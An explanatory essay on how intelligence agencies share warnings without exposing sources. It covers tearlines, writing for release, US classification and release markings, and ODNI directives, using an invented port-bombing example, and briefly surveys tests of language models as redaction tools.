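# Sharing Intelligence Without Exposing Its Source: Tearlines, Sanitization and Writing for Release, and Their Use for AI Incident Warnings

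## What can a warning give away besides its message?

Intelligence sharing means passing secretly collected information to someone outside the service that collected it, such as a police force, a company, an allied government or occasionally a rival one. Services share because the people who learn of a planned attack are often not the people who can stop it. But a report tends to contain clues to how its writers learned what is in it, and a reader may use those clues to discover an informer, a wiretap or a broken code. Governments have therefore developed drafting habits, labels and legal rules that let them share what they know without revealing how they know it.

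The source of a piece of intelligence is the person, intercept, sensor, partner service or document it came from. The method is the technique the collectors used to get it, such as codebreaking or access to a network. The originator is the agency that produced the report and controls what others may do with it. Sanitization means removing or changing anything in the report that would reveal the source or the method.

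### A report about a port

Suppose that an agency's officers write the following on 4 May. The port, the plot and the agency are invented.

> The group plans to drive a van carrying explosives into Port Averill through the east freight gate before dawn on 9 May. We judge that it will probably try. We learned this from a phone call on 3 May between the group's organizer and the driver, which we heard through covert access to the mobile network the organizer uses. Our confidence is moderate because the organizer is in a position to know the plan, but we have no second source.

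The port authority and the plotters would each get something different out of every part of it.

| Part | In the report | Value to the port authority | Value to the plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Van, east freight gate, before dawn on 9 May | What to look for, where and when | Proof that the plan is out, and a short list of suspects if few people knew the gate |
| Judgment | The group will probably try | Help in choosing between extra searches and closing the port | Little |
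| Source | A call between the organizer and the driver | None for the search, some for deciding whether to believe the warning | The exact conversation that leaked |
| Method | Covert access to a mobile network | None | A reason to leave that network |
| Date of collection | 3 May | Assurance that the plan is recent | One day's calls and meetings to go through |
| Confidence | Moderate, no second source | A sense of how much disruption the warning justifies | The knowledge that there is only one leak to close |

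The *Intelligence Guide for First Responders*, from the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team (JCAT), offers a usable test of what the port needs. JCAT brings US police officers, firefighters and medics together with federal analysts. The guide calls intelligence "actionable" when it is specific and detailed enough for somebody to take explicit steps to prevent a crime or an attack. The van, the gate and the hour meet that test on their own. Guards can search vans at the east gate without knowing about the organizer's telephone.

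The judgment and the confidence level help the port decide how much effort to put into its response. In JCAT's account of how US agencies write, "probably" and "likely" mean a better than even chance, while "we cannot rule out" marks an unlikely or even remote event with consequences serious enough to mention. Confidence is a separate scale for the scope and quality of the information behind a judgment, and "moderate" can mean that the information is credible and plausible but insufficiently corroborated. In this case, the agency knows only that one man told another something on the telephone. Once its officers delete the call from the warning, only the confidence level hints to the recipient, who will never see the sourcing, that the plan is not an established fact.

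A, warning can describe its source in general terms, rather than giving the full sourcing or none. The 2011 *Intelligence Guide for First Responders*, from JCAT's predecessor, the Interagency Threat Assessment and Coordination Group (ITACG), sets out the usual wordings. A threat report has a source line, and sometimes a context line on how the source got the information. The writer grades the source's access to the information, and its reliability based on past performance. Access counts as "excellent" for firsthand observation and for every technical source. For the port report, the source line would probably be "Sensitive source with excellent access".

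Those five words hide the organizer, the driver and the network, but they still reveal the type of source. ITACG's public guide reserves "sensitive source" for sensitive technical methods, so a plotter who saw the line could suspect that his phone was being monitored rather than that a friend had informed on him.

Describing an informer's reliability can help identify the informer. One of ITACG's sample lines describes an established source with indirect access, much of whose reporting has held up over the past eight years. That would reassure a police chief, but the group being informed on would start looking for someone who has been around for at least eight years. Some context is much less risky to include. A note that the information passed through a long chain of people, and that the original source can't be identified, warns the recipient that the story may have changed along the way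 and gives anyone looking for the informer almost nothing to use.

The fact is the hardest part to handle, because the port needs it. If the whole group has known about the east gate since April, the organizer can learn little about who talked from a police search there. But if he named the gate only once, to one man, by telephone, he can learn nearly everything from the same search, and he can see it by watching the gate, without reading the report. The agency could make the fact less specific and warn of an attempt at one of the freight gates between 7 and 10 May, but then the port has to pay for more guards at more gates for more days.

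### Who may read it

Classification is the official decision that information needs a certain degree of protection, together with the label that records it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set three levels for the United States, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorized disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower level when there is significant doubt about which applies. The order still defined the system in 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the US government.

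Levels apply to portions of a document as well as to the whole, and the originator has to mark each classified portion with its level. The officers in the example might mark the sentence about the mobile network Top Secret, the one about the call Secret and the one about the van Unclassified. They would also have to consider what the sentences reveal together. Under the Obama administration's order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals a further connection that itself needs protecting.

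Intelligence sources and methods fall into one of the eight categories of information that US officials may classify, and human sources get the longest protection. As a rule an official who classifies something has to set a date for its declassification, at most 25 years ahead. That ceiling does not apply to information that would clearly reveal a confidential human source. (The only other exception at this stage is for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.)

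To open a file, a reader needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. A need-to-know means that someone in the executive branch has decided that the reader requires this particular information for a lawful and authorized government task. The port's head of security needs to know the gate and the hour, but would have no need to know about the mobile network, even with a Top Secret clearance.

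Clearing more people would not help the port much either. ITACG reminds its readers that holders of classified information may pass it only to other cleared people with a need-to-know. Recipients of an unclassified version may face fewer restrictions on sharing it within their own jurisdiction. The head of security can read a Secret warning, but the guards who open the vans need to know what to look for, and they probably have no clearance. The least classified version is therefore likely to be the most useful at the gate.

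When there is an imminent threat to life, US rules let an agency head or a designee authorize officials to disclose classified information to people not otherwise eligible to receive it. Officials must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and must tell the originator promptly. The information stays classified afterwards. If the agency had heard the call on the night of 8 May, an officer could have used this rule to telephone the gatehouse lawfully.

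Suppose instead that there is time, and that a second agency wants to pass the report on. Under the order it may generally send another agency's classified information to other US agencies, local governments or private operators of critical infrastructure without asking, provided that the recipients meet the conditions for access. The originator can block this by marking the document as needing its prior consent. Intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON, for "originator controlled". A later directive, ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, bars anyone from removing an originator's markings without the originator's approval. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies.)

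There is a decent reason for this, although it can look like bureaucratic possessiveness and sometimes may be. The second agency sees "east freight gate" as a harmless detail because only the originator knows that two men discussed that gate on a single call.

Now suppose Port Averill is in another country. ODNI distinguishes disclosure, which means showing or telling a foreign recipient the intelligence without leaving a copy, from release, which means giving the recipient a copy to keep. An ambassador who reads the warning aloud to the interior minister and keeps the paper has disclosed it, but leaving the paper with the minister would be a release.

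In both cases, the minister learns about the van and the plotters may notice the searches. But if the ambassador hands over the paper, the minister's staff can copy it, compare its wording with last month's warning, or lose it. Disclosure avoids those risks but makes the port's briefing somewhat less accurate, because the officials who give it have to work from notes and memory. Officials whom each agency appoints for the purpose decide separately whether the ambassador may disclose the warning or hand over the paper.

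### What an agency loses with a source

The agency withholds details from the port so that it can keep getting useful calls from the mobile network. If the network were never going to yield another, the agency could tell the port everything and be no worse off.

In *Media Leaks Hinder Intelligence Gathering*, James Bruce (2007), an intelligence specialist writing for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued for secrecy by citing a plot to destroy transatlantic airliners that British authorities stopped in August 2006. He wrote that they could stop it because they had secretly tracked the alleged plotters and learned of the plot before anyone could carry it out. After the attacks of September 2001, critics had faulted US agencies for failing to "connect the dots"; Bruce replied that somebody has to collect the dots first. The case illustrates how valuable an undetected source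 can be, but it doesn't show how often exposure destroys one.

Suppose the access to the network would produce 12 more warnings if the group never found out about it, and each warning had a 50% chance of stopping an attack. The access would then stop six attacks on average. Including the sentence about the call in the port's copy wouldn't help the guards find the van, but suppose it raised the chance that the group discovers the access by 25 percentage points. On average, including the sentence would reduce the number of future attacks stopped by one and a half.

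Naming the gate is a closer call. Suppose it raises the chance of stopping the van by 40 percentage points and the chance of exposing the source by 5. If the source's access is worth six stopped attacks, the expected gain is 0.4 of an attack and the expected loss is 0.3, so the warning should name the gate. If the access were worth twelve, the expected loss would be 0.6, which would favor leaving the gate out even though the van is already on its way.

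Many people will find that conclusion repugnant, and there are other reasons to distrust it. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and the organizer may throw the phone away next week anyway. Future warnings also count only if the agency is willing to act on them, because a source stops no attacks if officials protect it by never using its information. The comparison is still the right one to make for each sentence of a warning. It usually justifies cutting the sourcing, which adds risk and little help, well before it justifies cutting the fact itself.

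The loss can also spread beyond the one group. Plotters who learn only that somebody overheard a call will change phones, but if they learn that the agency is inside the network and word gets around, every other target on that network may leave it too. A group that finds the leak and keeps quiet can do more damage by feeding the agency false plans. If the source is a person, exposure may get that person killed.

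### Ways of keeping the source out

A tearline is a portion of the report that mentions the van and the gate but leaves out the call, under looser controls and, where possible, at a lower classification. A release marking is a label listing the governments or readers who may receive the report. Writing for release means drafting the report from the start so that its intended outside readers, such as a foreign port authority, can receive it. Downgrading is an official decision to lower the classification of information, for instance from Secret to Confidential. To paraphrase, the officers reword what the organizer said so that nobody can match their text to his words. A cover source is a second, less sensitive source, real or invented, that could explain how the agency knew, such as a customs officer with doubts about the van's papers.

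ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Officials in either government may therefore soon have to write a warning of this kind to a rival. Which of these techniques would let them describe an AI incident without revealing how they detected it?

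## How is a report written so that part or all of it can be shared?

An agency can share a report by attaching a tearline to a secret version or by writing the whole report for release. ODNI sets the US rules for both in two short public directives, which cover deadlines, refusals and the words an agency may use about its source.

An agency withholds the most sensitive portions of a "tearline" document, and readers can tear off the rest, "literally or figuratively," and share it. Aftergood (2012) explained the term this way in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group.

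### Above and below the line

ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Directive 209, September 2012) sets the rules for tearlines. It defines a tearline as text that gives the substance of the fuller report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational information. A tearline must have looser controls than the fuller report and, where possible, a lower classification. A Secret report can therefore have a Secret tearline, as long as more people may receive it.

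The officers might produce the text below for the invented port report. The letters are portion markings: TS for Top Secret, S for Secret and U for Unclassified.

> (TS) We heard the call through covert access to the mobile network that the organizer uses.
>
> (S) The group's organizer discussed the plan with the driver by phone on 3 May. The organizer is in a position to know the plan. We have no second source.
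>
> TEARLINE
>
> (U) A group plans to drive a van carrying explosives into Port Averill through the east freight gate before dawn on 9 May, and will probably try. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. The source is potentially credible.

The guards can work from the last paragraph, and nothing in it mentions a telephone.

ODNI requires the facts and judgments in a tearline to be consistent with the original report. *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, the 2017 version of ODNI's Directive 208 and its companion rules on drafting, applies the same requirement to every sanitized product and extends it to confidence levels and the language of probability. The officers therefore can't change "probably" to "almost certainly" to get the port to act, or drop the word "moderate" because it makes the warning look weak.

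Making a fact less specific seems to be allowed. If the officers write "one of the freight gates, between 7 and 10 May", that is true whenever the original is true. Falsely naming the west gate to protect the call would break the rule. A recipient who gets a tearline can expect it to contain little detail, but should be able to assume that it isn't false. It can still mislead by omission, since the port's copy no longer states that the agency has only one source, and a single adjective is the only indication of this.

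ODNI lists eight categories of information that the writers may leave out:

- details that identify the source, and the operational information that goes with them
- counterintelligence information, which concerns foreign spies and the work of catching them
- information that a foreign government supplied under specific restrictions
- information about covert action
- information from sensitive liaison sources (liaison means dealings with other countries' services)
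- sensitive compartmented information, which even a reader with a Top Secret clearance may see only with separate approval
- information that a court order bars the agency from distributing
- anything else that the head of an agency exempts, with the prior agreement of the Director of National Intelligence

The category for compartmented information looks much wider than the category for sources. Agencies commonly put intercepted communications into compartments, and an agency that treated everything from the 3 May call as compartmented could leave out the van, the gate and the hour along with the network. The directive uses the word "may", so these omissions are optional and an agency is free to include the gate.

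The FBI's *Intelligence Information Report Policy Implementation Guide* (2010) helps report writers sort their sentences by distinguishing operational information from intelligence information. Operational information shows how the Bureau obtained, might obtain or plans to obtain something. Examples are when and how an agent contacted a source, the circumstances of their meeting, and how the source came to have the information. Intelligence information is what a reader can draw conclusions from and act on. The FBI concedes that some identifying details can be both, depending on the circumstances. The east gate is such a detail, useful to the guards and possibly to the organizer.

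Reports that contain threat information should generally be issued with tearlines, and ODNI requires them for threat reports marked ORCON (originator controlled). The requirement makes sense for ORCON reports because a tearline is in effect the originator's advance consent to share part of the text.

The duty has five exceptions: National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments on behalf of all the agencies; the president's daily brief; "sensitive series" reporting; finished products that draw on all kinds of sources; and periodic digests and compilations. It therefore applies mostly to raw reporting, such as one intercept or one informer's account. Most of these exceptions are reasonable, since the raw reports behind a finished assessment should have had their own tearlines. The exception for sensitive series is more awkward because it presumably covers the best-protected sources,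 so the reports that outsiders would find hardest to get can go out without a tearline.

### Asking for a tearline

Some reports arrive without a tearline, and some tearlines omit a detail the recipient needs. Suppose the port report reaches a US Coast Guard intelligence officer on 5 May, and the agency has left the gate out of the tearline.

Under ODNI's procedure, every agency names at least one contact point for tearlines, and the officer sends her request there. She explains what she wants the text for and who will receive it, and marks the request routine or urgent. A routine request should generally get a response within seven calendar days and an urgent one within 24 hours, but she has to justify the urgency. If she asks on 5 May, an urgent request should get an answer by 6 May, while the answer to a routine one could come on 12 May, three days after the van and too late to help.

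She may also propose the wording herself. This is sensible because she knows the port and can ask for only the detail the guards lack, perhaps "east freight gate". The originator must look for ways to accommodate her draft, but she can't use any of it without the originator's approval, because she doesn't know how the agency heard about the gate.

If the agency refuses, it must tell her within the same time limits and give its reasons. She can appeal to the head of the originating agency or to a senior official designated by the head. If the agencies still can't agree, their heads may take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. ODNI sets no deadline for either step. The plot could easily be carried out before an appeal that begins on 6 May is decided, which is a good reason to attach an adequate tearline to the original report.

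The 24-hour deadline applies to imminent or immediate threats to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. If Port Averill is in another country and no Americans are at risk there, the request would appear to be routine. ODNI's separate Duty to Warn directive may help, since *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024) describes it as covering threats to individual lives. But a threat abroad that endangered only money or machinery would fit neither rule well. A tearline for a foreign reader must also satisfy the rules on foreign disclosure, which have their own officials and grounds for refusal.

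### What the recipient learns about the source

When a tip is too new to have been assessed and names a specific American, a target or place in the United States, or a method of attack, ODNI requires an unclassified tearline that indicates how credible the source is. The directive provides two labels for this.

"Undetermined" means that the agency has too little information to assess the source, as would apply to a stranger who phones an embassy with a tip. "Potentially credible" means that the agency has some basis for judging the source credible. There is no label for a source who has been right for years or for one the agency believes is lying.

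The second label, "potentially credible", therefore covers a very wide range. It would apply to the organizer of the port plot talking freely to his own driver, and it might also apply to an informer on his second meeting whose first tip checked out. The police chief who receives the tearline can't tell these cases apart and may well want to. But the vagueness protects the source, because the label fits an intercept and an informer equally well. ITACG's "sensitive source with excellent access", the usual wording for a technical source, would give the plotters reason to suspect their phones.

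ODNI tells writers to include, as far as possible, all the available context on the source's credibility that does not reveal a source, a method or an operation. For the port, they could perhaps add that the source is in a position to know the plan. Whether that is safe depends on how many people are in such a position.

If an agency's view of the source's credibility changes after the tearline has gone out, or the context changes, it must tell the recipients in a timely manner. Suppose a call on 6 May suggests that the organizer was only boasting. The port should be told, because it is paying for extra searches. But an update can also expose the source. If the port calls off its searches that evening, a watchful organizer may connect the decision to what he said that afternoon. The agency also probably can't reach everyone who has the tearline, since unclassified text is easy to forward.

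Drafting becomes harder when several agencies have sources near the same plot. One may have access to the network while another runs an informer who drives for the group, and a sentence that is safe for the first agency's source could get the informer killed. For certain sensitive terrorism reports, an agency can therefore ask the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of ODNI, to call and chair a meeting. The requesting agency must identify the intelligence and share it with the other agencies concerned. Together they agree on the wording of the tearline, decide whether to release or only disclose it, and plan who will get it. The drawback is that more people learn about the source.

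Tearlines also feed the Department of Homeland Security's National Terrorism Advisory System. An "Elevated Alert" is general about timing and target, while an "Imminent Alert" concerns a credible, specific and impending threat or an attack already under way. ODNI requires the department to tell the originating agencies as soon as possible that it is considering an alert based on their information. The agencies must then supply tearlines by the department's deadline and state the period for which the content applies, if they know it. The port plot might qualify for an Imminent Alert, but a public alert would reach the plotters as quickly as the guards. Aftergood observed that the ODNI directive does not explicitly extend to sharing with the public. Its rules for these alerts are about the closest it comes to doing so.

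### Where the rules came from

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that agencies had information about some of the hijackers and failed to pass it on. In one of its examples, an FBI analyst met in June 2001 with agents investigating the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. She had reports about Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon. The reports came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and their markings barred her from sharing the contents with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. She did not ask for permission, and the agents did not get the contents.

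A tearline might not have solved this, because part of the obstacle was legal. The Justice Department wanted to keep intelligence work and criminal cases apart. But a paragraph already cleared for investigators would have spared the analyst the decision. Officials can lose a source and their career by sharing too much, but are seldom criticized for sharing too little. The commission concluded, in a passage Pfaff and Ripley quote, that procedures should provide "incentives for sharing".

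Tearlines predate the reforms that made them well known. In June 2004, before the commission published its report, Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet ordered the agencies to produce intelligence at several security levels, using methods that included tearlines and "write-to-release." The order read, "We will share, and we will protect sources and methods." Tenet kept the need-to-know rule that customers should receive only what they need, but added that they should receive all the information they need to do their work.

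That September, after Tenet had stepped down, the office of the Director of Central Intelligence followed up with guidelines on tearline reporting. In December the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act required the president to issue guidelines for providing information in its most shareable form, "such as by using tearlines", as Aftergood quotes the act. A 2007 memorandum dealt with unevaluated domestic threats. In 2012 ODNI replaced both the 2004 guidelines and the 2007 memorandum with Directive 209.

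### Drafting for the outsider

Writing for release developed alongside the tearline. The glossary of ODNI's *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008), the original version of Directive 208, calls it "proactive sanitization". Tenet's order had defined it almost identically, but described sources as "disguised" rather than "protected". Disguising a source is a separate technique that raises problems of honesty that leaving information out does not, though ODNI may have changed the verb only to soften the wording.

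Much of the work of making a report shareable comes before the writing. Under the 2017 directive, analysts should decide whether they are writing for a specific customer or a general audience, because the answer affects which sources they can use and how highly the report can be classified. When reports at several levels contain similar information of similar credibility, analysts should rely on the one with the lowest classification. In the port case, the intercepted call is the only source. If a customs clerk had also reported the plan in an unclassified message, and agents had good reason to believe her, the analysts could base the warning on her message and leave out the intercept.

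A report is also easier to share when facts and their sources are in separate sentences. If an officer writes "in a call on 3 May the organizer told the driver to use the east freight gate", the whole sentence is Secret because it reveals the source. If he describes the gate and the call in separate sentences, each gets its own portion marking, and a colleague can later extract the unclassified sentence about the gate without rewriting it. ODNI's 2008 directive recommends tools like this, along with templates, to avoid reworking reports after publication. It also tells producers to consult disclosure and release officers about how to make a report usable by more people.

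Writers can also put sensitive material in a separate version or annex. ODNI's 2008 directive encourages agencies to consider writing the base report at the "collateral" level, which means classified but outside the special compartments, with a note that a more highly classified version exists. A reader who needs the rest and has the clearance can ask for it. A small drawback is that all other readers also learn that more information exists.

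Written for release, the port report might look like this. The published timetable is as invented as the port.

> (U) The group will probably try to bring a van carrying explosives through Port Averill's east freight gate before dawn on 9 May, and the port should prepare for this. According to the port's published timetable, the gate opens to freight at 4 a.m., so the attempt is most likely between then and sunrise. Our confidence is moderate. The source is potentially credible.

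The guards get nearly the same text as the tearline, plus a useful line from an open source, which the writers added because they had the guards in mind. They could have put that line in the tearline too, but someone cutting down a finished report tends to think about what to remove.

The two kinds of report differ more in what everyone else receives. An analyst at another agency with the right clearances might be trying to work out whether the organizer's phone number appears in her own files. She can learn from the tearlined report that there was a call and how the agency heard it, but the releasable report omits both facts, so she won't learn them unless the agency also files a secret version. ODNI recognized this danger in its 2008 directive, which explicitly rejects writing everything at the lowest classification and allows for a definitive assessment that draws on all available intelligence,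 however secret.

### One open report, or a secret one with a tearline

The forms differ in when the work gets done and in who goes without something.

| Form | Time | What the outside reader lacks | What the cleared reader lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret report with a tearline attached | Some extra drafting before publication | The sourcing, and any facts in the eight categories that the agency leaves out | Nothing |
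| Tearline on request | A response within 24 hours if urgent, generally within seven days if routine, longer after an appeal | The same, but the requester can ask for a particular detail | Nothing |
| One report written for release | More thought before drafting, little work afterward | The sourcing, and whatever the writers decided not to use | The sourcing, unless there is a second version |
| Open report with a secret annex | Two texts to write and keep consistent | Everything in the annex | Nothing, if the reader can find the annex |

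The deadlines in the table come from the rules, and actual times may be shorter or longer. In 2008 ODNI wanted agencies to make tearlines detachable where feasible, so that the producing organization could post them automatically on less secret networks. An attached tearline posted this way should reach its readers about as fast as the full report.

The loss of sourcing is harder to fix. ODNI acknowledged that wide distribution may conflict with its own analytic standards, which require writers to indicate the quality of their sources. It suggested describing sources in general terms, using a numeric scale, making broad statements about credibility, and giving each tearline an identifying number that cleared readers can use to find the fuller report. These suggestions are reasonable, but the number doesn't help readers without clearance, such as the guards at the gate.

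Readers can also mistake two versions of one report for two separate reports. The FBI forbids its writers to issue both a restricted report and a standard report that repeats the same intelligence, because agencies that receive both may believe they have two sources. Cleared readers can compare the identifying numbers on a tearline and its parent report, but a port security chief who hears about the van from the Coast Guard and then from the city police can't. She may take the second warning as confirmation of the first, even though both came from one telephone call.

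Writing for release is probably the better default for a warning that many uncleared people must act on. The content matters more to them than the sourcing, and nobody has to wait for a request. A tearline is better when cleared analysts also need to weigh the source. Threat reports usually have both kinds of reader, which may explain why ODNI required tearlines for so many of them.

Senior officials have pushed for analysts to write more reports for release. In June 2021 Scott Berrier, who then ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress he wanted to "double down" on telling analysts to write for release, according to The Washington Times (2021). Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, testified that many of his agency's reports were already written for eventual release. The previous year, nine senior commanders had asked for more intelligence they could use publicly against foreign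 disinformation.

Practice seems to have lagged behind. In 2024 Pfaff and Ripley complained that some agencies preferred to publish finished intelligence only on Top Secret systems, where partners with a Secret clearance can't read it. Pfaff taught at the intelligence agencies' own university and Ripley worked at ODNI, so they were well placed to know, but they were also arguing for more openness. They credit declassified intelligence and terrorism tearlines with helping technology companies take down Islamic State propaganda. They may be right, but they don't trace any takedown to a specific tearline, so the example is weak evidence of how much tearlines achieve.

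### The rules in 2026, and drafting by machine

Both directives were probably still in force in late 2026. A July 2026 copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists them, and in August the ODNI policy library still described its contents as active policies. The FAS list gives January 2017 for the latest version of Directive 208 and September 2012 for Directive 209. However, ODNI has archived its website and no longer updates it, so a recent change might not appear there. ODNI's list also carries a notice that the policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

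The office that sets the rules is also shrinking. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in July that the acting intelligence chief, Bill Pulte, was cutting its staff by 30%. The director decides final appeals over tearlines, and the National Counterterrorism Center chairs the meetings on sensitive sources. The cuts may not have affected the people who do this work, but they probably haven't made it faster.

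A language model could plausibly speed up the drafting. As of December 2026, no US agency appears to have announced using one to write tearlines or releasable reports, but several have announced related uses. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revealed that AI tools had scanned tens of thousands of documents, including files on the Kennedy assassinations, to help determine what should stay secret, according to Latin Times' *Tulsi Gabbard Fed Potentially Classified Documents Into AI to Determine*. In September, Dent (2026) reported in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* on plans to use AI for Freedom of Information Act requests, and warned that the government might withhold even more as a result.

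The closest official project is at the Pentagon. In October 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to begin within six months (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. One motive is speed, as the Air Force said in its August notice to potential suppliers that manual classification keeps the department from sharing data quickly enough (reproduced in Intelligence Community News, *Air Force posts ACME RFI*).

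ACME's task is to classify information, not to rewrite it for outsiders, but the risks overlap. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that an automated system could misclassify material faster than people do, and officials might then share something sensitive without anyone noticing. Wallin also worried that faster declassification would give an adversary more small pieces of information from which to infer a secret.

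*RedacBench* (2026) tested how well eleven language models remove sensitive material from text. Two rounds of an adversarial redaction method removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements, but a single remaining statement could be enough to expose an informer. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did consistently better than others with this method, so newer ones would probably remove more. With every model and method, though, removing more sensitive material made the remaining text less useful.

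The other experiment is closer to a tearline because it used a cyberattack report, a kind of document that organizations want to share. For *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), researchers planted identifying details in one incident report and gave it to three models with different instructions. When the prompt put privacy first, at least one model caught each planted detail, but the models also removed too much. When it put usefulness first, all three missed the same three internal network addresses. One report is a tiny sample, but the researchers argue persuasively that the models followed whichever goal the prompt gave them, and that nobody had written a policy on which details a shared report must keep and which it may lose. Directive 209 supplies part of such a policy in its eight categories, though a model would still have to identify which category a given detail belongs in.

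To draft a tearline, an AI model must be given the classified report, but ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet or to an environment not accredited for such material. An agency would therefore need a model running inside its own classified network, which is feasible but rules out ordinary commercial chatbots.

Within those limits, a model could probably write a good port tearline in seconds and check that it kept the words "probably" and "moderate". But drafting is unlikely to take up much of the seven days. Someone has to decide whether the east gate is safe to name, and the report doesn't contain the answer. The answer depends on how many people in the group knew about the gate and how often they mentioned it. To get the model's help with this, an officer would also have to give it the agency's other intercepts.

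## Who decides what a foreign government may receive, and why is the answer so often no?

If Port Averill is in another country, someone has to decide whether its government may receive the warning, however carefully the officers have drafted it. In the United States, officials of the agency that collected the intelligence usually decide. They have to justify a release, and they can almost never release some kinds of intelligence, including much of what a foreign government would most like to know. They also face more personal risk from releasing too much than too little.

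### What the markings allow

Release markings settle many cases before anyone requests release. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016) defines these markings, though later editions may differ in detail.

| Marking | The originator's decision | What a holder may do without asking the originator |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) | No foreign government, organization or citizen may have it in any form | Pass it to cleared Americans who need it |
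| REL TO USA, followed by a list | The countries or groups on the list may have copies; for all others it counts as NOFORN | Give copies to the listed recipients through official channels |
| DISPLAY ONLY, followed by a list | The listed recipients may see or hear it but not keep it | Show it to them while the document stays under US control |
| RELIDO (releasable by information disclosure official) | None yet; a senior disclosure official may decide | Take it to such an official, who need not consult the originator |
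| ORCON (originator controlled) | The originator wants to control who gets it | Share it with readers on the original distribution list, and with others the originator has approved in advance |

ORCON restricts American readers as well as foreign ones. An agency can combine it with NOFORN, REL TO or DISPLAY ONLY, but not with RELIDO, which would let others make the release decision that ORCON reserves for the originator. A report marked both ORCON and REL TO may go to the listed governments in its original distribution, but nobody may send it further until the originator agrees.

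RELIDO lets a disclosure officer decide whether to release a report, but the marking does not itself authorize release. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* strongly encourages its use because that officer may be quicker to reach than the originator. When the originator has cleared a report for a new recipient, the same guidance requires disclosure officers to re-mark it before it leaves the US government, to protect relations with other services. Presumably the worry is that a recipient could read the list of countries cleared to receive the report. If the port's government saw its own name beside Japan's, it would know that Japan had the report too, and it could notice which of its neighbors were not listed.

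Most reports have paragraphs with different markings, and the label at the top has to match the most protective of them. In the port report, the sentence about the van might be releasable to the port's government, but the sentence about the mobile network would make the whole document NOFORN. A report can also become NOFORN without containing a NOFORN paragraph. In one of ODNI's examples, one paragraph is releasable to Australia and Canada and another is marked RELIDO. Nobody has refused to release the second paragraph to those two countries, but nobody has approved it either, so the whole report must carry NOFORN.

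When an analyst writing a finished product reuses material that has no release marking, a default applies. If the material is classified, dates from 28 June 2010 or later and has no other distribution controls, the analyst marks it RELIDO. If it is older or has a control such as ORCON, the analyst marks it NOFORN unless the originating agency has decided to release it. Foreign government information that arrives without a release marking is also NOFORN by default.

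An ally can therefore be barred from receiving information that it supplied. A foreign intelligence official described such a case to Byman for *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The official's service had given information to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it was later labeled NOFORN. The rule for unmarked foreign material may explain why.

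### A request under Directive 403

ODNI's rules for foreign disclosure and release are in Directive 403, dated March 2013. FAS reported that the directive first became public after a Freedom of Information request.

Suppose that on 5 May the US embassy in the port's country wants to give the interior ministry the sentence about the van. If the agency had marked the sentence REL TO that country, the embassy could hand it over. If the sentence were RELIDO, or had no controls, a disclosure official outside the originating agency could approve its release. But the agency has marked it NOFORN, so the embassy has to ask the agency for permission.

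The head of the originating agency can approve a disclosure, as can the senior disclosure authority whom the head appoints and the disclosure officers to whom that authority delegates the power in writing. All of them must be government officials, not contractors. Eligible recipients are foreign governments, international organizations and coalitions of states. A private company is not eligible unless the Director of National Intelligence decides otherwise. If a private company runs Port Averill, the classified warning has to go to the ministry, which would then need US permission to tell the port. The ministry could pass on an unclassified tearline without that permission.

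Under ODNI rules, the official must first find that sharing fits US security and foreign policy objectives and that "an identifiable benefit" to the United States can be expected. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (Policy Guidance 403.1) gives examples of benefits, including support for US diplomatic or security policy, support for an alliance, and help to US intelligence work. Another is getting information or services of similar value in return, so a release can openly be a trade. Saving foreign lives is not listed by itself, but an official who wanted to warn the port could easily describe the warning as support for US security policy.

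The test of adequate protection is harder to pass. The official must be confident that the ministry will not pass the intelligence to anyone else without the originator's approval, can and will protect it about as well as the United States does, and will not use it for another purpose or in a way that harms US interests. The evidence might be a counterintelligence assessment of the ministry or the embassy's opinion of it.

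In exceptional cases, ODNI permits a release to recipients whose safeguards are probably inadequate, if the expected benefits outweigh the damage from any likely compromise. With the invented figures used earlier, naming the gate was just worthwhile, because it gained 0.4 of a stopped attack and lost 0.3. If the ministry leaks badly enough to double the chance of exposure, the loss rises to 0.6 and the gate should be left out. The case for release is weaker still with a rival government, because that is who the agency is hiding its source from.

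The originator should generally answer a routine request within seven working days, or explain the delay and give a date. Seven working days from 5 May is 14 May at the earliest, five days after the van. ODNI recognizes that exceptional cases may need a faster response but sets no deadline for them. A US official told Byman that in practice a request "can be a day, it can be a month".

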